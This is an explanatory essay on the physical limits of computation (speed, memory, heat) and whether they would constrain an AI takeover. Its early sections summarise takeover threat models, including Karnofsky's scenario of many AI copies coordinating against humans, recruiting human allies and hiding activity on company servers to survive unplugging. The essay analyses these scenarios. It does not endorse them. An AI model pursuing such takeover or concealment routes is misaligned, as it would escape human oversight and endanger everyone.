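# Physical limits of computation and what AI takeover scenarios require

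## What would it mean for a law of physics to limit an AI takeover?

The physical limits of computation are the bounds that the laws of physics set on how many steps any information-processing device can take per second, how much it can store, and how little heat it can give off while it works. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, published one of the best-known limits in 1961, and for decades people mainly used such results to ask how far computers could still improve. More recently, people have applied the limits to artificial intelligence, because some researchers think that AI systems could one day take control of humanity's future against human wishes. AI systems run on physical machines, so the laws of physics may bear on whether such a takeover is possible and how quickly it could happen. The answer depends on how much computing a takeover would need compared with how much physics permits.

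### Bits, operations, joules and watts

A bit is the smallest unit of information, the answer to one yes-or-no question. A letter of plain English text usually takes up eight bits. An elementary operation changes a physical system from one state to another, fully distinguishable state, such as by flipping one bit. Turning on a light switch is a large and wasteful example. The transistors on a computer chip are smaller switches that turn on and off billions of times a second. The fastest neurons in a brain fire about a hundred times a second, as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares note in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

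People who build AI systems count in a bigger unit, the FLOP, which is one floating-point calculation, such as multiplying two numbers stored in the computer's version of scientific notation. Each FLOP involves many elementary operations. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, illustrates the minimum with the multiplication of two eight-bit numbers into one eight-bit result. Sixteen bits go in and eight come out, so the chip erases at least eight bits, or about ten counting the intermediate steps. FLOP/s is the number of FLOPs per second. An Nvidia H100, a chip that AI companies have bought in very large numbers, performs roughly 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. If all eight billion people on Earth did one multiplication a second, they would need about a day and a half to match one second of that chip's work. An "H100-equivalent"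 is the amount of hardware that can do the same work as one H100.

Joules measure energy, and watts measure how fast it is used, with one watt equal to one joule per second. Lifting an apple by a metre takes about a joule. An electric kettle draws two or three thousand watts. A server with eight H100s draws about 10,000 watts, according to the physicist Dan Roberts in *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*, which is like running four kettles day and night. The energy in a stock of fuel limits how many calculations a machine can do in total, however slowly it does them, while the power supplied by a power station limits how many it can do per second.

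Dividing the server's speed by its power gives a little under 10^12 FLOP per joule. Forethought uses a round figure of 10^13 for current hardware, which suits newer chips working with lower-precision numbers. The two figures are about one order of magnitude (a factor of ten) apart. Some of the gaps between today's machines and the physical limits are far wider than six orders of magnitude, or a factor of a million, and in those cases an error of one order of magnitude doesn't change the conclusion.

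### Takeover and takeoff

An AI takeover is an event or process in which AI systems gain decisive control over humanity's future against human wishes. This excludes a dictator or company seizing power with the help of AI, which Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists separately as human takeover. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky uses "defeat" to mean that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He excludes subtler things such as manipulation and misinformation.

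Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it, whether or not a takeover follows. *AI Takeoff*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, calls a takeoff "soft" if it lasts years or decades and "hard" if it lasts minutes, days or months. Writers disagree about when takeoff starts and ends. According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measures from a system at about human level to one vastly more intelligent than all of present-day humanity combined. A report from the foundation Open Philanthropy measures from the point when AI could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to the point when it could automate 100 per cent. That is about where Bostrom's period starts, so the two hardly overlap. A physical limit that took effect only far above human ability could therefore stop Bostrom's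 takeoff partway without affecting Open Philanthropy's.

Takeoff and takeover are better kept apart, because either could happen without the other. The LessWrong entry makes takeover sound like the last stage of takeoff, because it ends takeoff when AI is capable enough "to control the fate of civilization". But a vastly superhuman system that kept doing what people asked would be a takeoff without a takeover. Karnofsky describes how a takeover could happen without a takeoff. The AI systems in his main argument are no more capable than a skilled person working remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing than running one copy of it, so whoever had the machines to train the first could use them to run an enormous number of copies. He writes that what matters then is "the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans".

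His argument is conditional on the systems coordinating against people, and he puts off the question of why they would. He also grants that unplugging servers would make things harder for the AIs, but he expects a large population of them to find a way round it by recruiting human allies or hiding what they do on a company's machines. Neither is measured in FLOP, so computing power is only one of the things a takeover requires. A limit on computing could prevent a takeover only by making computing power too scarce.

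Yudkowsky and Soares also write on the If Anyone Builds It site that strong superiority "on one or two dimensions" may be decisive. Their historical example is the Spanish conquistadors, whose brains were no different from those of the people they conquered. The conquistadors also had smallpox and many thousands of local allies, so the example is better evidence that a limited advantage can be decisive than that the advantage must be intellectual.

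An AI takeover may require much less than what researchers usually mean by superintelligence. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), reserves the word for a system that reliably outperforms groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years, across virtually every field. To take over, an AI needs enough of an advantage over the humans who would resist it, and their abilities are fixed and fairly modest compared with what the laws of physics might allow.

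### Ceiling, supply and requirement

To tell whether a law of physics limits an AI takeover, we have to compare three quantities. The ceiling is the most computing that physics permits, the supply is the computing that exists or that people or AI systems can soon build, and the requirement is the computing a given scenario needs. Each can be stated in FLOP/s, joules, watts, or the time a signal takes to cross a machine, and a scenario that looks easy by one measure may be hard by another.

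If a takeover scenario needs more computing than physics allows, no machine will ever carry it out. If it needs less than is already available, a shortage of computing is no obstacle and any safety must come from somewhere else. The case in between is the most awkward, because the scenario's feasibility then depends on whether and how fast the supply can grow. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, meaning computing capacity multiplied by gains in software efficiency, has been growing about tenfold a year. Each year, hardware gets 1.5 times better for the money, spending rises 2.5 times, and algorithms become 3 times more efficient. The researchers round the product, 11.25, down to ten and warn that each factor is uncertain. At that pace, a scenario that needs a thousand times today's effective compute is three years away, whether the physical limit is a million or a trillion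 times higher still.

A better algorithm gets more out of each operation without increasing the number of operations a chip performs. One can count this gain as extra supply or as a lower requirement, but not as both. A limit on operations per second also doesn't determine how much thinking can be done with each operation.

The requirement is the hardest of the three quantities to estimate. Physicists can derive ceilings from well-tested theory, and analysts can count chips and power stations. But nobody has observed a takeover, so any estimate of what one would require depends on the scenario assumed.

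A limit binds if removing it would change the outcome, and it is loose if it lies far above anything that anyone has reached or needs. The speed of light is a loose limit on cars. No car will ever exceed 300,000 kilometres per second, but a car on a motorway does about 33 metres per second, nearly seven orders of magnitude less. If the speed of light were a hundred times higher, nobody would get to work any sooner, because air resistance, engine power, tyres and traffic laws already keep cars far below it.

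The same constant matters for a computer chip. Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, points out that a chip running at five billion cycles per second allows 200 trillionths of a second for each cycle. Light travels about six centimetres in that time, which is close to the size of the chip. Signals in metal wires are slower and cannot cross the whole chip within a cycle, so designers have to plan around the delay. Whether a limit matters therefore depends on the machine and the task as well as on the law. It can also depend on the question, because a limit might determine how fast something happens without determining whether it happens.

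Markov sorts many limits on computing into loose and tight ones in this way. For example, he compares estimates of how long Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, could continue. Seth Lloyd, who worked out what an "ultimate laptop" running at the limits of physics could do, and the physicist Lawrence Krauss both calculated when fundamental physics would stop the doubling. Their upper bounds were 150 and 600 years. The chip industry's own roadmap at the time projected only 10 to 20 years, for reasons of technology and cost. Markov calls the longer figures "too loose to obstruct the performance of practical computers". Forethought, which estimates how far AI could advance before reaching physical limits, also warns that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before then.

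A limit may also rest on an assumption about how the machine works. Chipmakers print circuits with laser light, and the standard formula for how sharply a lens can focus implied that their 193-nanometre lasers could not print features below about 69 nanometres. They still used those lasers for the 45- to 22-nanometre generations of chips, by altering the pattern on the mask so that the blurred image came out right. The optics was correct, but the formula had assumed that the pattern on the mask must look like the circuit. The Landauer limit, the least heat a device must release when it erases a bit, has a similar condition, since it would not require a computer that erased nothing to release any heat.

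### Why people turn to physics

Most attempts to foresee the effects of AI rely on trends or comparisons. Some writers compare AI to electricity or the internet, others to nuclear weapons or the emergence of humans among the other apes, and their forecasts largely follow from the comparison they choose. Trends are also a weak guide to AI systems that improve AI systems, for which Genewein and colleagues find "no historic precedent" to fit a forecasting model to.

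An argument from physical limits doesn't rely on precedents or trends. Roberts argues that because an AI system is a physical object, a set of chips that heat up the room they are in, physical limits apply to whoever builds it, human or AI. He separates these limits from economic ones, such as how much of the world's money can go into a single machine, and technological ones, such as how much further silicon transistors can shrink. A clever enough engineer or AI might get round the economic and technological limits, but not the speed of light, unless present physics is wrong about it.

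Limits this general are hard to apply to specific feats. Roberts's example of an ultimate limit is that about 10^37 AI chips, gathered in one place, would collapse into a black hole. He then asks what an AI could do with 10^37 chips that it could not do with 10^36, which is another way of asking whether the limit is binding. For answering questions and doing science, he sees no reason to think physics will be an obstacle. For two more alarming feats, making artificial life through the internet and simulating a person so exactly that the person could not tell, he says he does not know. Genewein and colleagues list the speed of light, the Landauer limit and other bounds on any superintelligence, but add that such limits do not easily yield predictions about whether it could do a particular thing, such as "curing" ageing.

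People can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same physics. One is that the limits make a takeover implausible. The computer scientist Tim Dettmers, in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), asks readers to consider "the physical reality of computation", which he thinks the debate usually leaves out. A forum post, *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen*, uses the Landauer limit to argue against runaway growth in machine intelligence, and a commenter replied that even its most pessimistic assumptions would not rule out such growth. Both pieces are about how capable AI can become, so they bear on takeover only if it requires the kind of AI they argue is impossible.

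The other conclusion is that physical limits leave enough room for a takeover to be plausible. *The Problem*, a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, gives as its first point that there is no ceiling at human-level ability. It notes that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, but concedes that today's hardware is far less energy-efficient than the brain. The two sides disagree most directly about energy. Yudkowsky has estimated that the brain is about six orders of magnitude short of the thermodynamic limit on efficiency, which would leave machines a great deal of room to do better. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, a post written in reply to him, disputes that figure and treats the alleged error as a reason to doubt his whole forecast.

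## How fast can matter compute, and how much can it store?

Bremermann (1962), in *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination*, proposed one of the earliest limits on computing. He wanted to know how much trial and error nature or a computer could get through, and conjectured that no system, living or artificial, can process more than 2 × 10^47 bits per second per gram of its mass, including its power supply. By processing a bit, he meant sending it along a channel inside the machine, such as the wires between the processor and the memory.

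### Bremermann's limit

A machine can act only on information that takes some physical form, such as a hole in a paper tape or the energy of a particle. Suppose a machine has eight units of energy, where one unit is the smallest energy difference it can detect. If a single particle carries all the energy, it can be at any of nine levels, from zero to eight, which is enough for about 3.2 bits. Two particles that carry up to four units each have five levels each and together hold about 4.6 bits. The best division is eight particles that each have either one unit or none, which hold eight bits. The number of bits is therefore at most the total energy divided by the smallest detectable difference.

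Einstein's equation E = mc² gives the total energy in a mass m. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, as Bremermann interpreted it, implies that measuring an energy to within ΔE takes at least h/ΔE, where h is Planck's constant, about 6.6 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. A machine can therefore distinguish more energy levels only by working more slowly. Dividing the total energy by h gives a maximum of mc²/h bits per second, which is 1.36 × 10^50 bits per second for one kilogram. Bremermann's figure is slightly higher because he rounded up.

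He thought the estimate was generous because some of the machine's mass has to go into measuring equipment, accurate results need redundancy, and he had left out thermal noise. He also admitted that the argument did not "penetrate all the ramifications of the problem", so he published it as a conjecture.

Bremermann used it to show that some tasks are hopeless. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running for the age of the Earth, could not process more than about 10^93 bits. Chess has about 10^120 possible sequences of moves, and a grid of 100 by 100 black or white squares has about 10^3000 possible patterns. He concluded that raw speed would not solve pattern recognition or theorem proving. No machine will ever search every game of chess, but chess programs beat the best human players by searching a tiny fraction of them.

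The limit does constrain searches that have no such shortcut. Cryptographers have used it to decide how long a secret key should be. At Bremermann's limit, a computer as massive as the Earth could try every 256-bit key in about two minutes, if each try took a single operation. The same computer would need about 10^72 years to try every 512-bit key. An attacker, human or AI, would have to find a flaw in the cipher or steal the key.

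Bremermann's number has held up better than his reasoning. Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* reports that critics accused Bremermann of misreading the uncertainty relation. Aharonov and Bohm had shown in the 1960s that measuring an energy precisely does not have to take a long time. The relation limits how fast a system can change. A system whose energy is spread over a range ΔE needs at least a time of h/4ΔE to reach an orthogonal state, meaning one that a measurement could distinguish from the first with certainty. Critics also pointed out that different states can have the same energy, which Bremermann's counting of energy levels overlooks.

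### How quickly a bit can flip

A system with a small chance of being at a very high energy can have an enormous energy spread, ΔE, but a modest average energy. The corrected relation, h/4ΔE, would allow such a system to change almost instantly. In 1998, *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, by Margolus and Levitin, added a second limit that depends on the average energy alone. A system with average energy E above its ground state, the lowest energy it can have, needs at least h/4E to reach an orthogonal state. Both limits hold at once, so the longer of the two times is the minimum.

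A single bit shows where the formula comes from. In quantum mechanics, a system can be in a superposition, a combination of two or more energies. Each part of the combination has a phase, an angle that turns at a rate equal to that part's energy divided by h. A bit made from equal parts of zero energy and energy 2E has an average energy of E. The phase of the zero-energy part stays fixed, while the other phase turns 2E/h times per second and so takes a time h/4E to make half a turn.

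Both hands start out pointing the same way. We compare a later state with the first by averaging the two hands, counting +1 for a hand pointing in its original direction and −1 for one pointing the opposite way. At the start the average is (1 + 1)/2 = 1, because the state is identical to itself. After half a turn it is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so the two states are orthogonal and the bit has flipped. Another half-turn flips it back.

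One might hope that a cleverer mixture of energies would flip sooner. To rule this out, let p_n be the share of the state that has energy E_n, and let ħ stand for h/2π. The overlap between the first state and the state at time t is

S(t) = Σ p_n e^(−iE_n t/ħ).

Its real part is the sum of p_n cos(E_n t/ħ). Margolus and Levitin then use the fact that, for any x that is not negative,

cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x).

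Putting x = E_n t/ħ for every energy and adding up the results gives

Re S ≥ 1 − 4Et/h + (2/π) Im S.

When the two states are orthogonal, the real and imaginary parts of S are both zero, which leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, or t ≥ h/(4E). The inequality for the cosine fails when x is negative, so E must be measured from the ground state.

A system can therefore make at most 4E/h flips per second, or about 6 × 10^33 per second for each joule. Some publications, including the summary of Margolus and Levitin's paper, give half that number. The higher rate applies to a bit that flips back and forth between two states. A system that passes through a long series of states, each distinguishable from all the others, needs h/2E for each step, which gives the lower rate. Lloyd uses the higher rate for simple logic operations, and the factor of two doesn't affect anything that follows.

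The machine must contain the joule in this calculation but doesn't have to use it up. In Lloyd's description, a computer can take energy from a battery, put it into a logic gate and return it to the battery after the operation. The theorem therefore does not give the number of operations per joule consumed, which is what the figure of 10^12 or 10^13 FLOP per joule for today's hardware measures. A separate law, the Landauer limit, governs how much energy a computer must turn into heat.

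Laboratory devices already flip bits as fast as the theorem allows. In early quantum computers that stored each bit in the magnetism of an atomic nucleus, the energy at work was that of the nucleus in a magnetic field, and the bit flipped in exactly the minimum time for that energy. These machines were still slow, because the energy was tiny. Noisier systems cannot match them. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* is the first complete list of the cases that reach the limit — 

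and, as the 2025 paper proves, a system with some random chance of being in every one of its possible states, as anything warm has, is never among them.

Sharing a fixed amount of energy among many gates does not raise the limit on their total flips per second, though parallel hardware helps with tasks that split into independent pieces. A single gate with one joule can flip 6 × 10^33 times per second. A thousand gates with a thousandth of a joule each can flip only 6 × 10^30 times per second apiece, which adds up to the same total. In general, N gates that share an energy E each run at 4E/(hN), so their combined rate is 4E/h for any N.

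### How much a region can hold

A system that can be in 2^m distinguishable states can store m bits. Entropy, a quantity from the physics of heat, measures the number of states in the same way, so a limit on entropy is also a limit on memory. In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed such a limit from a thought experiment about black holes. Imagine dropping a box of information into a black hole. The box and its entropy disappear from view, while the hole grows and gains entropy of its own. Total entropy must not fall, so the box cannot have held more than the hole gains. The Bekenstein bound that follows from this is

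I ≤ 2πRE/(ħc ln 2)

where I is the number of bits, R is the radius of a sphere around the object and E is its total energy, including mc².

For one kilogram, E is 9.0 × 10^16 joules. A one-litre sphere has a radius of 6.2 centimetres. Multiplying 2π by 0.062 and by 9.0 × 10^16 gives 3.5 × 10^16. Dividing this by ħc ln 2, which is 2.2 × 10^-26, gives a bound of about 1.6 × 10^42 bits.

Lloyd's estimate for the same kilogram and the same litre is 2.13 × 10^31 bits, nearly eleven orders of magnitude lower. He imagined turning all the mass into radiation and calculated the radiation's entropy. Filling a litre, the radiation would have a temperature of 5.87 × 10^8 kelvin. Its entropy is four-thirds of its energy divided by its temperature, or 2.04 × 10^8 joules per kelvin. Dividing that by k ln 2, the entropy of one bit, gives the number of bits. He counted only photons, but even ten thousand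 times as many kinds of particle would raise the figure only tenfold.

The two numbers differ because the Bekenstein bound applies to anything, while Lloyd estimated what a litre of hot radiation can hold. A given amount of energy would store the most bits if each photon had as little energy as possible. But low-energy photons have long wavelengths, and only a few different long waves fit inside a small box. Extra photons in the same wave add very little information because they are indistinguishable. Most of the photons must therefore have short wavelengths and high energies, so the same energy is enough for far fewer of them.

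The Bekenstein bound grows in proportion to R times E, while the entropy of radiation grows as that product to the three-quarters power. Three-quarters of the bound's exponent of 42 is 31.5, very close to Lloyd's exponent. Only a black hole reaches the Bekenstein bound, and one that filled the litre would have about seven times the mass of the Earth.

Physicists also disagree about which kinds of information the bound covers. *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?* (2023) tests it on a communication channel, where information has a precise definition. The bound holds for ordinary bits and for qubits, their quantum equivalents. It does not generally hold for "zero-bits", a weaker quantum resource that lets a receiver check whether a message matches a particular guess, unless the sender is restricted as well as the receiver. This exception is only a technical one here, because nobody has proposed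 an AI system that stores knowledge in zero-bits.

### The ultimate laptop

Lloyd combined the limits on speed and memory in an imaginary computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre, which uses all of its mc² for computing. Multiplying 9.0 × 10^16 joules by 4/h gives 5.43 × 10^50 operations per second, exactly four times Bremermann's limit. The two results are this close because any argument of this kind uses Planck's constant to convert an energy into a rate, and so gives mc²/h multiplied by some small number.

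The ultimate laptop has 2.13 × 10^31 bits of memory, and each bit flips about 2.5 × 10^19 times per second. A signal travelling at the speed of light takes a third of a nanosecond to cross the machine, and in that time each bit flips roughly ten billion times. The machine therefore suits only tasks that split into a great many nearly independent parts.

If the laptop used its whole memory, it would have no solid parts. From outside it would look like a plasma at more than half a billion kelvin, or in Lloyd's words "a thermonuclear explosion or a little piece of the Big Bang". Lloyd assumes that someone could still set and control the exact state of every particle. He concedes that this is far beyond present practice, and that quantum computers work at low energies because low energies are easier to control.

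A particle collider is the closest thing to such a machine that anyone has built. Lloyd calculated that a collision between two heavy nuclei at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York lasts about 10^-25 seconds, long enough for some 10^4 operations on 10^4 bits. An experimenter could "program" it only by choosing how the nuclei collide, and it would compute only the outcome of that collision.

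Squeezing the laptop makes signals cross it faster. At the extreme, it becomes a black hole with a radius of 1.5 × 10^-27 metres, hundreds of billions of times smaller than a proton. It still performs 5.43 × 10^50 operations per second, because its energy is unchanged, but it holds only 3.8 × 10^16 bits, about five million gigabytes. A signal gets round the hole in about the time a bit takes to flip, so every bit can affect every other at each step. The hole would evaporate in about 10^-19 seconds, after at most 10^32 operations. Reading the answer would require decoding the hole's radiation, which is possible only if black holes return the information that falls into them. Lloyd treats that as an open question.

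He also estimated how fast matter could compute without being converted into energy. A kilogram contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei, and each could store one bit. Electric forces between nuclei and electrons can flip each bit about 10^15 times per second, for a total of 10^40 operations per second.

| One kilogram as | Operations per second | Bits stored | Flips per bit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
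| Hot radiation filling a litre | 5.4 × 10^50 | 2.1 × 10^31 | 2.5 × 10^19 |
| A black hole | 5.4 × 10^50 | 3.8 × 10^16 | 1.4 × 10^34 |
| Ordinary matter | about 10^40 | about 10^25 | about 10^15 |

Ordinary matter is so much slower because nearly all its energy stays in the mass of its particles. By the Margolus–Levitin theorem, a machine performing 10^40 operations per second needs at least 1.7 million joules of energy taking part in the computation. That is about what burning 40 grams of petrol releases, and one part in fifty billion of the kilogram's mc². Memory falls by only six orders of magnitude, and Lloyd expected engineers to get closer to the limit on memory than to the limit on speed. Getting data in and out would be hard, though, because reading 10^23 bits one after another at 10^12 bits per second would take thousands of years.

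For questions about AI, 10^40 operations per second is the more useful ceiling, because a machine could reach it without exploding. That rate is still far beyond any existing machine. Even if each FLOP took a million elementary operations, the kilogram would match 10^19 H100s.

These figures count all changes of state, whether or not they are useful, and a hot gas changes state constantly without calculating anything a person would want to know. *On the Interpretation of Energy as the Rate of Quantum Computation* suggests that energy is the rate of raw physical computing, given a suitable definition of "amount of computing". In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd applied the same counting to the whole universe and found that it can have performed at most 10^120 operations on 10^90 bits, excluding any bits stored in gravitational degrees of freedom. That is about as many operations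 as there are possible games in Bremermann's chess example. A limit on useful work would also have to account for the need for a program, a way to load it and a way to keep errors out.

### The heat from mistakes

Errors are a problem for the ultimate laptop even in theory. A computer can in principle calculate without erasing information, but it cannot avoid errors, and correcting an error means erasing the wrong bit. The Landauer limit applies to that erasure, so correcting errors produces heat.

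Lloyd supposes that the laptop radiates its wrong bits away at the temperature of its memory, 5.87 × 10^8 kelvin. A square metre of surface at that temperature can radiate about 7 × 10^42 bits per second. The laptop is small and performs more than 10^50 operations per second, so he finds that it overheats unless fewer than about one operation in 10^10 goes wrong. Even at that error rate, 4 × 10^26 watts must flow through it, slightly more than the Sun gives off. Energy equal to the laptop's mc² would have to enter and leave in less than a nanosecond.

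Better cooling would not make the design workable, because wrong bits cannot leave the machine faster than light, and this alone keeps the tolerable error rate to a few in 10^10. Lloyd concludes that such a computer would have to run more slowly than the maximum. On his assumptions, the figure of 5.43 × 10^50 is therefore an upper limit, but physics gives no reason to think that a working machine could come near it.

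### Does every step have to flip something?

The Margolus–Levitin theorem limits how often a system can reach an orthogonal state. Applying this limit to computing requires assuming that each step of a calculation takes the machine to such a state. Jordan (2017) showed in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* that a quantum computer can break this assumption.

His machine uses one group of qubits for the calculation and another as a clock, whose pointer moves along a line with one position for each step. Fixed physical laws link the two groups, so the machine carries out the next step when the pointer moves forward and undoes a step when it moves back. If the pointer were always at one exact position, each move would produce an orthogonal state and the theorem would limit the speed in the usual way.

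Jordan instead starts with the pointer spread out like a long wave, over about as many positions as the calculation has steps. He adds idle steps at both ends of the line, so that the whole wave begins before the first real step and finishes after the last one. The wave passes through only about three orthogonal states, however many steps the calculation has. It is roughly like a long train, which can pass a thousand railway sleepers while moving forward by only its own length. The theorem limits how many of its own lengths the wave moves, not how many steps it passes.

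A broad, smooth wave also has very little energy. For a calculation of G steps, the energy falls as 1/G² but the speed falls only as 1/G, so the number of steps per second per joule grows in proportion to G, without limit. The timing of each step is very uncertain, but the uncertainties are linked, so the steps still happen in the right order. In one example, with twice as many idle steps at each end as real ones, the machine has at least an 88 per cent chance of having finished the calculation when someone looks.

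The result has several caveats. Jordan's basic machine gets slower as the calculation gets longer, and it beats the supposed limit only because its energy shrinks faster than its speed. To run ever faster at a fixed energy, it would need ever stronger forces between its qubits, and he leaves open whether any design could avoid this. The clock also needs about one qubit for every step, although he describes ways to shorten it. Nobody knew whether such a machine could correct its errors, which is very important because it works by keeping a delicate wave intact.

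Sinitsyn (2017), in *Computing with a single qubit faster than the computation quantum speed limit*, raised the same doubt about error correction and objected that Jordan had simulated a computer without giving a complete algorithm. He offered his own smaller example. Given a long string of zeros and ones, the task is to count the ones, divide the count by 2n, and answer with either 0 or n, choosing one that is not the remainder. If n = 2 and the string has eight ones, dividing 8 by 4 leaves a remainder of 0, so the only correct answer is 2.

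An ordinary computer flips at least one bit of its memory for every 1 that arrives. Sinitsyn instead uses a single qubit, pictured as an arrow, and turns it by one nth of a half-circle each time. Most of the arrow's positions can't be reliably told apart, but the two possible answers correspond to opposite directions, which one measurement at the end can distinguish. Each small turn needs one nth of the energy of a full flip made in the same time. Small errors in the angle add up, and he estimated that the trapped-ion qubits of 2017 could handle a string of about 10,000 digits with a 10 per cent chance of error, or about 1 per cent using a majority vote of three qubits. The puzzle is artificial, and the only practical use he gives is cheating at an unusual kind of roulette, but one working example is enough to refute the claim that every computing step must obey the theorem's time limit.

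The review *Quantum speed limits* (2017) repeats Jordan's conclusion that energy alone does not determine computing speed. *Complexity Is Simple!* (Cottrell and Montero, 2017) points out that Lloyd's argument requires each gate to produce a state orthogonal to the previous one. Classical computers meet this condition because every intermediate result is a definite pattern of zeros and ones, and any two different patterns are orthogonal. Every gate that changes the pattern therefore takes at least h/4E, and the total rate stays below 4E/h whether the gates work in turn or side by side. Quantum gates that barely change the state are not bound by this limit, and Cottrell and Montero describe a quantum system that gets from a simple state to an arbitrarily complicated one in the time of a single flip. *Quantum Computational Complexity* (2021) attaches the same condition to Lloyd's bound.

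The H100 and the other chips that run today's AI systems are classical computers in this sense, so the limit still applies to them. Jordan's challenge removes it only for some quantum computers that nobody has built.

*Thermodynamic Limits of Quantum Search* (2026) partly replaces what was lost with a limit that also covers steps between non-orthogonal states. The limit applies to a self-contained quantum computer and counts the energy of everything that controls it, including lasers. Including this control energy matters more for Sinitsyn's example than for Jordan's. Sinitsyn counted the energy with which a magnetic field acts on the qubit, but not the energy of the equipment that makes the field, whereas Jordan's machine already runs by itself.

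Jordan suggested that other facts would still limit the speed of computation, such as how closely qubits can be packed and how fast signals travel between them. An operation on two qubits cannot finish before a signal has passed from one to the other. If a litre holds 10^25 atoms with one qubit on each, light takes about 1.5 × 10^-18 seconds to get from an atom to its neighbour. If every atom were paired with a neighbour and each pair completed one operation in that time, the kilogram would perform a few times 10^42 operations per second. Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter is lower mainly because a gate that relies on the electric force between two charged particles takes about 200 times as long as light takes to pass between them. Lloyd derived that delay from the same relation between energy and time that Jordan questions. Dropping the relation would therefore raise the limit for a kilogram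 of ordinary matter by less than a factor of 1,000.

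## How much heat must a computation give off?

Real computers turn nearly all the energy they draw into heat, though in principle a computer could reuse the same energy from one step to the next. The operator has to supply that energy and remove the heat, so the heat per calculation determines how much computing a power station can support. Landauer found the minimum heat that physics allows for one kind of step, erasing a bit.

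### Erasing one bit

Suppose a memory stores a bit as the position of a particle that can sit in either of two hollows, left for 0 and right for 1. If both positions are equally likely, the memory's entropy is k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and 2 is the number of possible states. Erasing the bit means putting the particle in the left hollow, wherever it started. Afterwards the memory has only one possible state, so its entropy is k ln 1, which is zero.

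Total entropy cannot fall on average, so the surroundings must gain at least the k ln 2 that the memory has lost. Surroundings at temperature T gain an entropy of Q/T when they absorb heat Q. The heat must therefore satisfy

Q ≥ kT ln 2.

Erasing one bit at 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, gives off at least 2.87 × 10^-21 joules of heat. At that minimum, one joule is enough to erase 3.5 × 10^20 bits.

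Computers erase bits even when nobody deletes a file. An AND gate takes in two bits and puts out a 1 only if both are 1. When it puts out a 0, the inputs could have been any of three pairs, and unless the chip has kept the inputs, there is no way to tell which pair it was. Landauer called such steps logically irreversible. A NOT gate, which swaps 0 and 1, loses no information because the input can always be worked out from the output, so the limit does not apply to it.

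A colder computer can give off less heat for each bit it erases, but a refrigerator then has to pump that heat into warmer surroundings. Even a perfect refrigerator working between 3 and 300 kelvin delivers 100 joules to the warm side for every joule it takes from the cold side, which exactly cancels the saving.

### Measuring the limit

Nobody tested Landauer's argument for half a century, because the heat was too small to measure. *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) describes in detail the first test, done in 2012. The experimenters held a glass bead, two micrometres across, in water with a laser that jumped back and forth between two points. The bead could rest at either point, and its position stored one bit. To erase the bit, they dimmed the laser until the bead could hop between the points, moved the water so that it dragged the bead to one side,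 and turned the laser up again. They filmed the bead and calculated the heat from its path and the force on it.

Slower erasures gave off less heat. A curve fitted to the results levels off at 0.72 kT for an infinitely slow erasure, compared with the predicted kT ln 2, or 0.693 kT. The limit applies only to the average, and in some runs the bead gave off less heat than the limit, or even absorbed some, because random kicks from the water happened to push it the right way. One weakness of the experiment is that the researchers averaged the heat over only the successful runs, and the bead ended up on the wrong side at least one time in twenty.

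Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, achieved complete erasure by steering a smaller particle with computer-controlled electric forces. The heat came to 0.71 kT, give or take 0.03. They also ran a control in which they lowered and raised the barrier in the same way but did not push the particle to either side, so it ended up left or right at random and no information was lost. The heat from the control, extrapolated to very slow cycles, was 0.05 kT. This makes the result much more convincing, since the only important difference between the two procedures is the erasure. Some physicists and philosophers still dispute the theoretical argument for the limit, as Jun and colleagues note, but sceptics now have to explain why erasing a bit gives off the predicted heat when nearly the same procedure without erasure gives off almost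 none.

Later experiments have used electrical circuits, nanomagnets and quantum systems. Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026), in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, used a microscopic lever that vibrates about a thousand times a second. Erasures lasting about a fifth of a second came within 1 per cent of the limit. Faster erasures give off more heat, and over most of the range the heat above the limit is inversely proportional to the time taken. An erasure that lasts ten vibrations, or nine milliseconds, takes about 1.1 kT.

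How slowly a device must run to get close to the limit depends on the device. For the same extra heat, the lever is about two thousand times faster than the glass bead, because it settles much sooner after a disturbance. The experiments therefore don't show that a computer near the limit would have to be as slow as they were.

They do not show that ordinary electronics can reach the limit either. In *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells*, Shimizu, Chida and colleagues (2025) tested a silicon version of DRAM, the main working memory of most computers, which stores each bit as electric charge. They could count single electrons and erase as slowly as they liked, but the heat always exceeded the limit, and the excess grew as they made the erasure more reliable.

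The cause is the structure of the device. The glass bead can rest in either of two hollows, whereas the charge in a DRAM cell has only one natural resting level. A stored bit is a charge held away from that level, and when the cell releases it, energy is lost as heat. Shimizu and colleagues expect the same constraint across much of modern electronics, because most circuits consist of transistors and capacitors connected in this way. Getting close to the Landauer limit would then require a different kind of device, not just a smaller or slower version of the present one.

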